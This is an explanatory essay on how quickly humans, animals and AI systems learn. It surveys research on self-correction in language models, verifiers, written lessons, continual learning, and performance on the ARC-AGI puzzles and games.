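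Lee and colleagues regard it as an open question whether students learn at very different rates. The estimate from ten attempts is no more definitive than the original. The replication with 15,000 students doesn't settle the question because it used the same model on the same kind of data.

Measuring progress by time instead of attempts gives a different result. *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* reports that the fastest of 36 adults learning Python moved through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. The quicker learners also wrote better programs at the end, so they had not simply rushed. But a person can get through more lessons per session by reading or solving exercises faster, without needing fewer exercises. The figure therefore mixes learning speed with solving speed, which Koedinger's count of attempts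 separates.

Even if people all learn at about the same rate, as Koedinger and colleagues report, learning speed could still be essential to general intelligence. Nearly all people have two lungs, so the number of lungs cannot explain why some run faster than others, but running still requires lungs. Similarly, a shared learning rate could not explain differences in intelligence between people, but it might separate people from other animals or from machines. Studies that compare people only with each other cannot test this.

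### Monkeys that learned how to learn

Harry Harlow, an American psychologist, published the best-known animal experiment on the subject in 1949. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects and could pick up only one. The same object always covered a piece of food. After several trials, Harlow brought out a new pair, and the monkey had to learn which of those objects covered the food. Medin (1972) notes that the monkeys worked through 344 such problems and learned the first ones only gradually.

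On the first trial with a new pair of objects, a monkey can only guess. After that, it has all the information it needs, since it should keep choosing the same object if it found food and switch if it did not. By the end of the series, Harlow's monkeys usually chose correctly from the second trial on, even when their first guess was wrong. They had learned a way of solving such problems, which Harlow called a "learning set".

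The monkeys learned quickly from their errors, but this was not self-correction in the strict sense, because the task did not require them to notice a mistake by themselves. When a monkey found nothing under the object it had chosen, it could tell that the choice was wrong and, since there were only two objects, that the other one was right.

Learning a problem and learning how to learn also develop at different ages. *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response, and discrimination learning set* (Harlow, Harlow and colleagues, 1960) compared monkeys aged 60 to 360 days. Their ability to learn a first pair of objects stopped improving at about 150 days. None of the age groups formed learning sets as well as adults, and the youngest hardly formed them at all. So a monkey's good score on one new problem was a poor guide to whether it would get better at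 learning others.

Comparative psychologists hoped to use learning sets to rank species by intelligence, and early results seemed to put monkeys well above rats, but the rankings depended heavily on the task. Rats do poorly when they must tell objects apart by sight, yet Slotnick and Katz showed in 1974 that rats readily form learning sets when the problems use smells. In 1982 the British psychologist Euan Macphail argued that no experiment had established any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, because differences in perception, motivation or the test situation could explain the results. Many of his colleagues thought this went too far, but his warning still applies to any single test of learning speed, since a low score may mean only that the test suits the learner badly.

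A learning set is also narrow. Harlow's monkeys learned to quickly solve problems in which one of two objects always hides food. If the food alternated between the objects, the habit they had learned would mislead them until they learned the new pattern. For both the monkeys and Woodrow's volunteers, quick learning on one kind of problem is therefore weak evidence of quick learning in general.

### Intelligence without new memories

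Some people with brain damage can no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. The most famous was Henry Molaison, known as H.M., who had severe epilepsy. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, which is crucial for forming such memories. The seizures eased, but afterwards he could hold new information in mind for only about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* He could not learn to recognise the hospital staff.

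H.M.'s IQ remained above the population average of 100. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives scores of 116 at age 44, some 17 years after the operation, and 112 at age 71 to 72. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* describes a similar pattern in seven people with severe memory impairment and damage to the hippocampus on both sides. Their mean IQ was 105, against 109 for a healthy comparison group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

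These cases show that a mind can have general intelligence at a given moment without still forming lasting conscious memories, at least if IQ tests measure general intelligence. They do not show that intelligence can exist without any learning. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* recounts that H.M. could still learn motor skills and, after years of walking from room to room, the layout of his house.

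H.M. had also learned to speak, read and reason long before the operation. A better test would be someone who never had a normal memory. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged at birth or in childhood. The three forgot the events of the day, but learned to talk and read and did reasonably well in ordinary schools. Evidently they could still store facts, so their cases do not show that a person could become intelligent without lasting learning.

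Self-correction may survive amnesia as well. K.C., who lost the ability to form new memories of events after a motorcycle accident in 1981, kept his working memory and his control over his own thinking, according to *Memory as Social Glue*. A person needs both to catch a slip and correct it while the sentence is still in mind. H.M. is a less convincing example, because researchers found problems in his use of language. Either man would probably have forgotten a correction once the conversation moved on, and could have made the same mistake the next day.

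A defender of the learning criterion can reply that IQ tests don't measure what these patients lost. Most test questions take a minute or two and require no memory of the previous day. The psychologist Donald Hebb and the surgeon Wilder Penfield had a similar worry about testing patients with frontal lobe damage. After Penfield removed part of both frontal lobes from a 27-year-old man with epilepsy, the patient's IQ rose from 83 to 94. According to *Hebb and Cattell*, they concluded that the tests were inadequate for detecting the damage and proposed studying how patients learn in social situations, adapt to drastic change and organise their own affairs.

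*Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a patient who was studying for a PhD when an inflammation of the brain damaged his hippocampus on both sides. Afterwards his verbal IQ was 116 and his language and perception were normal, but twenty-seven months later his poor memory had forced him to give up the degree.

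## How can an AI system correct its own mistakes?

A language model with fixed weights can detect a mistake but, like the amnesic patient K.C., cannot by itself carry the correction into the next conversation. The harness around the model can partly compensate by storing notes, and developers can retrain the model. There are four ways to correct a mistake, which differ in where the error signal comes from and how long the correction lasts.

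Suppose a model writes a program that averages a list of numbers, but the program would crash on an empty list because it would divide by zero. The model may reread its work before finishing, find the problem and add a check for empty lists. It does this without outside feedback, and the correction exists only in its context.

Alternatively, the harness runs the program on some test cases. The empty list crashes it, so the harness copies the error message into the context and the model tries again. Here a verifier detects the mistake, but the model still has to work out what caused it and how to fix it.

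The model can also write itself a lesson, such as "check for empty lists before dividing". The harness saves this sentence to a file and adds it to the context of later attempts. The lesson lasts as long as the file does, but it has no effect unless the harness retrieves it when it is relevant.

Finally, a developer can train the model on this failure and others like it. Training changes the weights slightly, which makes a correct program more likely in every later conversation without the model having to look up a note.

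| Mechanism | Source of the error signal | What holds the correction | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising within one answer | The model itself | The context | Until the conversation ends |
| Revising after a failed check | A verifier | The context | Until the task ends |
| Written lessons | A verifier, a simple rule or the model | Saved text | Until someone deletes or replaces the text |
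| Changing the weights | Training examples or rewards | The weights | Until later training overwrites it |

Only revision without outside help is self-correction in the full sense. A model that writes and runs its own tests is a borderline case.

### The arithmetic of revision

A second look can do harm as well as good, since a model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let p be the model's initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it repairs, and b the share of right answers it spoils. Then:

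new accuracy = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then corrects a fraction c = 0.3 of its wrong answers, or 6 of 20. If it also spoils a fraction b = 0.05 of its right answers, it loses 4 and ends with 82 correct. If b is 0.10, it loses 8 and ends with 78. Its score stays at 80 when b is 0.075.

For a model that starts at 95% accuracy, the break-even point is only about 0.016, because the model has far more right answers to spoil than errors to fix. Revision therefore becomes riskier as a model improves, unless it also gets better at leaving right answers alone.

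*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to repeated rounds of revision. If b and c stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches c ÷ (b + c), whatever its starting value. In the example, this limit is about 86% when b is 0.05 and 75% when b is 0.10. If b is zero, accuracy approaches 100% as long as the model has some chance of repairing each error. The predicted accuracy closely matched the results of eight models over five rounds. The rates could still change over many rounds, since a model may repair its easy errors first and be left with the hard ones.

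### Revision without help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one revision and to 89.0% after two. The accuracy of Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

Earlier researchers had reported gains from such procedures, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. This method sets b to zero, because the model never revises a right answer. Without access to the correct answers, the models could not reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct.

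Extra rounds also take computing time that could be used differently. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated one another's answers, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per question, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to revise its answers well. Simpler methods had failed in two ways. A model trained on recorded corrections got better at fixing the recorded mistakes but not its own new ones. A model rewarded for a correct final answer learned to give its best answer first and then not change it.

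The SCoRe method trains a model in two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answer close to the one it would have given before training, so that there are still mistakes to correct. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a heavy penalty for the reverse. An answer checker supplies the rewards during training, but the model has no checker when it is used.

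On a set of competition mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After SCoRe training, revision raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Most of the improvement in revision came from leaving right answers alone. The share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers that it corrected rose only from about 10% to 14.5%.

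By mid-2026, unaided revision usually helped. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers on several kinds of task. Taken together, the models did better on every benchmark after revising. The gains were largest on SAT problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Finding such values can take a long search, but checking them is easy. On other tasks, the models still changed many right answers to wrong ones, as shown by these rates calculated from the two studies' results.

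| Model and task | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired (c) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, competition mathematics | 52.6% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 41.4% |
| The same model after SCoRe training | 60.0% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 73.5% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 34.5% |
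| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert multiple-choice questions | 34.2% | 16.0% | 27.3% | 35.4% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 thus revised SAT answers very well but multiple-choice answers poorly. *MatSciBench* (2025) found a similar problem in materials science, where checking an answer takes nearly as much knowledge as producing it. When five models without reasoning training revised their answers, they made 342 worse and 233 better. In most of the answers that got worse, the model had criticised something correct. The net loss was greatest on easy questions, as the formula predicts, because the models had more right answers there to spoil.

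### Blind spots

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it does not use knowledge it has. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which success drops when the error appears to be the model's own. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% when it is in the model's own answer, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%.

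Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could evidently already correct many of these errors. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own answers. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Ordinary training conversations contain almost no examples of a writer correcting their own error, whereas the examples used for reasoning models contain many. Training one small model on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

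These were mostly planted errors, often in problems the model could otherwise solve. When Tsui showed models errors they had made themselves, but presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The errors they missed may come from gaps in knowledge, which a reminder to look again would not fill.

Reasoning models have also had less success correcting their own errors. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models wrote after reaching a first answer to mathematics problems. Over 90% of the later checks confirmed the existing answer, whether or not it was right, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checks took up 17% to 48% of the models' output and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. But the study did not count errors that a model fixed before giving its first answer, and much of the useful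 correction may happen then.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that models' checks after an answer mostly repeat the earlier reasoning and seldom identify why an attempt failed. Asking models for the cause of the failure and for alternatives could help them fix mistakes they had previously failed to correct. *FoE* (2026) reports that reflection becomes rarer and shallower when a model produces further solutions. When researchers inserted a hint that something was wrong, 67.1% of the responses within a first solution were real corrections. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals were more common than real corrections.

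*RiddleBench* (2025) found that QwQ 32B, a reasoning model released in early 2025, identified flaws in its own reasoning only 17.3% of the time, compared with 44.1% for another model's reasoning. The gap suggests a blind spot, but the two sets of errors were different. A model's own errors come from puzzles it has already failed to solve, so they may be harder for it to detect.

### What a verifier adds

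A stronger model may help when a model cannot judge its own answers. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had small open models answer each problem four times and then asked a checker to choose among the answers. Compared with a majority vote, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.3 percentage points lower when the model checked its own answers and 3.5 to 5.9 points higher when a stronger model checked them with the same instructions.

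A checker has to outweigh the evidence that the vote already provides. Suppose an answer with three of the four votes is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and an answer with one vote is right 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). A checker's approval should override the vote only if the checker is more than 16 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. The small models approved their own reasoning far too readily to meet that threshold.

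A crash or a rejected proof is a more objective sign of a mistake than a second model's opinion, but an agent usually has to decide for itself what to test. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They identified each agent's first complete solution, rebuilt it separately and graded it with the benchmark's official tests, which the agent could not see.

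The agents checked their work more than 99% of the time, but detected only 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they detected. Failing an agent's own checks was stronger evidence than passing them, since 93% of the solutions that failed were wrong but only 52% of those that passed were right. Accuracy still rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one, much more than Kang and colleagues found for reflection without such tests. The tasks and models differed, so this comparison is rough.

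An agent may miss an error because it builds the same mistake into its test. If it misreads the units in a problem, both its program and its expected result can be wrong in the same way. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found such a shared error or an untested assumption in 71 of 249 failed submissions of engineering simulation programs.

A model can usefully check its own work if it does so under different conditions. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), it can compare separate attempts and investigate where they disagree, focus on one claim at a time, and look up or recalculate something the original attempt left out. None of this helps if every attempt contains the same error and no check covers it.

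A model also has to act on the verifier's results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a system that tests whether the web links in an answer work. GPT-5-nano used the link checker but kept proposing links that had already failed, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were dead, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.1 in the same system.

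Repeated checking can be expensive. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a harness that makes a model propose, check and refine its solutions to the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. The harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

### Lessons carried into the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives language models a memory of their mistakes without changing their weights. One model attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a model then writes a short explanation of what went wrong. The system includes the latest one to three explanations in the prompt for the next attempt.

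In a text-based household game, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went looking for a lamp and failed. It then wrote down that it should have found the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to that desk and succeeded. Over repeated attempts, agents that used such written lessons completed 130 of 134 tasks.

The results in programming depended on how reliably the system could detect its errors. Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. The system wrote its own tests in both cases. Only 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP, so the system stopped revising too early more often on MBPP.

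Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tried it on 50 hard problems in another programming language, Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding tests without written lessons left the result at 60%. Adding lessons without tests lowered it to 52%, because the system made harmful changes to working programs. With both, it solved 68%. Lessons apparently help only if a reliable check has first found a mistake.

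These lessons helped with new attempts at the same task, which is a modest kind of learning. On a simulated shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its lessons were unhelpful. *VeriHarness* goes further by using experience from earlier checks to guide later ones, again without changing the model's weights. How much systems gain from repeated attempts and whether those gains carry over to new tasks are separate questions.

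### Changing the weights without losing old skills

Correcting a mistake by changing a network's weights requires no retrieval, but it can damage other abilities. This damage, called catastrophic forgetting, happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. For example, a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂ might produce the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires an output of 2 for the inputs 1 and 1, and the network has learned it with both weights equal to 1. Task B requires an output of 3 for the inputs 1 and 0.

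Training on task B alone raises the first weight from 1 to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because the second input is zero. The network now solves B, but its output for A has risen from 2 to 4. It has forgotten A, even though weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, because training on B did not penalise errors on A. Mixing old examples with new ones would have led it to the shared solution, but developers must then store the old examples and keep training on them.

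Test-time training avoids much of this problem by adjusting the weights for one task at a time. An ARC puzzle typically comes with three solved examples, which supply the error signal. The system trains briefly on them, often along with altered versions such as rotated grids, and then uses the adjusted network to answer the puzzle. Chollet and colleagues credit the method with the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 ARC competitions, including 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $0.20 per puzzle. A system that starts each puzzle from the original weights keeps its old skills but doesn't accumulate new ones.

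After long training on a series of changing tasks, a neural network can lose its ability to learn anything new, partly because many of its units have stopped contributing. Continual backpropagation mainly addresses this problem. It extends backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how much each weight contributed to an error, by regularly replacing a small number of the least useful units with new ones that have random incoming weights. Forgetting is a different problem, because a network can keep learning well and still overwrite its old skills.

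### Does learning have to continue in use?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects even to the phrase "continual learning" because, he says, "all learning is continual" and the separate training phase is the oddity. He estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

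Sutton and Javed's main argument is the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation of it. Whatever an agent knows is therefore an approximation, which may work in one place or year and fail in the next. No amount of advance training can cover everything, so the agent has to keep updating. Sutton and Javed reject synthetic data (computer-generated training examples) as "a big mistake". They consider catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, though this has yet to be demonstrated in very large networks.

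A defender of fixed weights can accept nearly all of this and still argue that updates can be stored outside the weights. A model's knowledge also changes when it reads updated notes before each task. A long context can hold a lot of experience, and Reflexion improved with at most three short lessons. People can read, correct and delete notes much more easily than weights, and adding a note does not overwrite an old skill. Developers can also train the next version on a model's failures, which updates the weights every few months instead of every day.

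The disagreement is largely about what a note can hold. A sentence can easily record a changed password or a customer's preferences, but not a skilled translator's sense of which phrase sounds natural, and a page of advice rarely turns a beginner into an expert. H.M., a patient with amnesia, could improve at a motor skill without remembering the practice sessions. A model with notes can have a complete record of its practice, but it must reread that record each time to gain the skill. A model with fixed weights could do a job for years as well as a person who keeps learning only if its notes made up for the skills it doesn't retain, or if the job changed slowly enough for the model's next release to catch up.

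## Can AI master an unfamiliar task with as little experience as a person?

Within six months in 2026, AI systems went from failing almost completely to outperforming the typical successful human player at short computer games that come without instructions. The player has to work out how each game works and win it in as few moves as possible. The games belong to ARC-AGI, a series of tests that Chollet began in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Language models usually play with fixed weights, so they have to keep what they learn in their context or in files. The games therefore show how much a system can learn without changing its weights, at least over a few hundred moves.

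### What the static puzzles measured

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the original version, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to colour in every enclosed area, or to extend each line until it hits a wall. The solver then gets the first grid of a new pair and has two attempts to produce the second. The rules rely only on ideas that children usually acquire before age four, such as objects, simple shapes and counting. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

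Everyone gets the same examples, so the test holds experience constant and measures the resulting skill. Because each puzzle has its own rule, memorising old puzzles should not help much. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test's third version, reports that the best of 913 teams in 2020 solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse than that program, even as they grew larger. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

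Higher scores came from systems that adapted to each puzzle while solving it. Test-time training reached 53.5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained the model on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with several steps. People need about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the original. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public, but the winning entry in that year's competition solved only 24%. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%, and in November GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams also passed 85% in the 2026 competition, in which programs must run offline.

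These scores may overstate how much the models learn on the spot. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. A new test puzzle will then resemble many the model has trained on. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of such familiarity in Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test presents colours as digits, and the model's reasoning correctly translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The researchers could not tell whether Google had trained on ARC puzzles deliberately, or how much the training helped.

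At least one system has learned from very few examples. CompressARC, a tiny network with 76,000 weights, starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone. It solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and it cannot be relying on memorized puzzles because it has not trained on any others. However, it is slow, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes do not help. Players know they should win, but not what counts as winning or what the keys do.

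*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called ls20, in which the player carries a symbol to a goal. The symbol must first match a target, so the player has to touch markers that rotate or recolour it. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. Players have to discover all of this by trial and error.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough for random moves to win it occasionally, while later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. To test for novelty, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

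ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and reserves another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. Scores on the public games are weak evidence of learning because a program can replay a successful human game. ARC Prize released a program that does this and scores 100%.

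To set a human standard, ARC Prize invited members of the public to 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each candidate game, with a single attempt each. A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level. On this basis, ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person can solve all of them.

The recordings in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that people completed 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35.

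### Counting moves

A player's score on a completed level depends on its number of actions, compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. ARC Prize used the second-best player's count until April 2026, when it switched to the median because one lucky early choice could set an unreasonable standard. The baseline excludes people who got stuck, so matching it is harder than matching an average person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

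Squaring makes wasted moves expensive. A player that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 earns only 1% for the level. ARC Prize also stops a model after five times the human number of actions, by which point the level would be worth at most 4%. Later levels carry more weight, because they usually require a fuller understanding of the game. Suppose an AI system plays a game with five levels as follows:

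| Level | Weight | AI's performance | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Same number of actions as the baseline | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Same number of actions as the baseline | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | Same number of actions as the baseline | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | Twice as many actions | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The system earns 7 of 15 points, or 46.7%. If it had played level 4 as efficiently as the baseline, its score would have been 66.7%. If it had instead finished level 5 that efficiently but still wasted moves on level 4, its score would have been 80%. This example leaves out the small, capped bonus that the full rules give for beating the baseline. The benchmark's total is the average score across all the games.

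The static puzzles gave every solver the same examples, but in the games players choose what to try, and every trial counts against their score. Action efficiency therefore measures learning speed fairly directly, although it combines the moves a player needs to understand a game with those needed to win it. It does not measure solving speed, because time spent thinking, running code or waiting does not affect the score.

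### How the early models failed

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. Two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers reviewed 160 recordings of these two models. They used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand.

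The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a small picture. Opus knew by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as a version of Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and ball, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. Prior knowledge can slow learning when it suggests the wrong hypothesis.

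Winning a level sometimes made matters worse. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake, and winning gave Opus no reason to look for it. The next level required the player to push shapes into place, which exposed the mistake, but Opus kept its false theory and never recovered.

The models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept returning to other possibilities. In the game ar25, for example, it named the central mirror effect but still went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

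### Memory and the harness

Some of this confusion may have come from the harness. In July 2026, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%, seemed so poor at simple games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes, so the model had to interpret the game again at each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

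OpenAI changed both settings by using its own harness, which kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but he accepted this as long as testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

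In September, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for the semi-private games, by how much reasoning the testers asked for (costs are to the nearest thousand dollars):

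| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal in the Standard harness, although Astra did better there with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

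At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, with even a model able to win needing much more exploration.

Astra's notes may help to explain its success. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. It also recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and its unfinished plans. Opus 4.7 had often seen the same kinds of facts without turning them into a usable set of rules.

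ARC Prize defends both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares all models through the same simple interface and leaves each model to choose what to remember. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results.

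The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because human players kept their thoughts between turns and remembered why they had made their last move. It also contains no advice about the games, so it cannot supply the solution. The Standard harness still tests something useful, because a worker who learns over months cannot keep every thought and must choose what to record.

Scores from different harnesses are not comparable. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concedes that its own coverage did too. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is a gain of 55 points within two months, so better memory alone does not explain Astra's result.

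Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, followed in November by 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. Its table does not give the harness for each score, but Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used an adapter. Some smaller models still did very badly, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.82% in October.

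### What a better harness can add

Besides preserving memory, a harness can test a model's understanding of a game. In Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, the model writes its theory of the game as a program. The harness runs the program on all past moves and reports any wrong predictions. The model can also use the program to search for a good sequence of moves before making any. While the model carries out a plan, the harness compares each result with the program's prediction and stops the plan at the first mismatch.

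On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in Schema. Zeng and colleagues then removed one part of Schema at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checks against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without tools for planning | 59.2% |
| With a theory in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
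| Without stopping at a failed prediction | 52.4% |

The largest loss came from continuing after a sign of error. In one level of ls20, the model assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. Without the automatic stop, it made 42 more moves after its first failed prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the moves made without the automatic stop came after a failed prediction within the same plan. Noticing mistakes promptly is therefore a large part of learning these games quickly. But Schema detects failed predictions for the model, which only has to work out what they mean.

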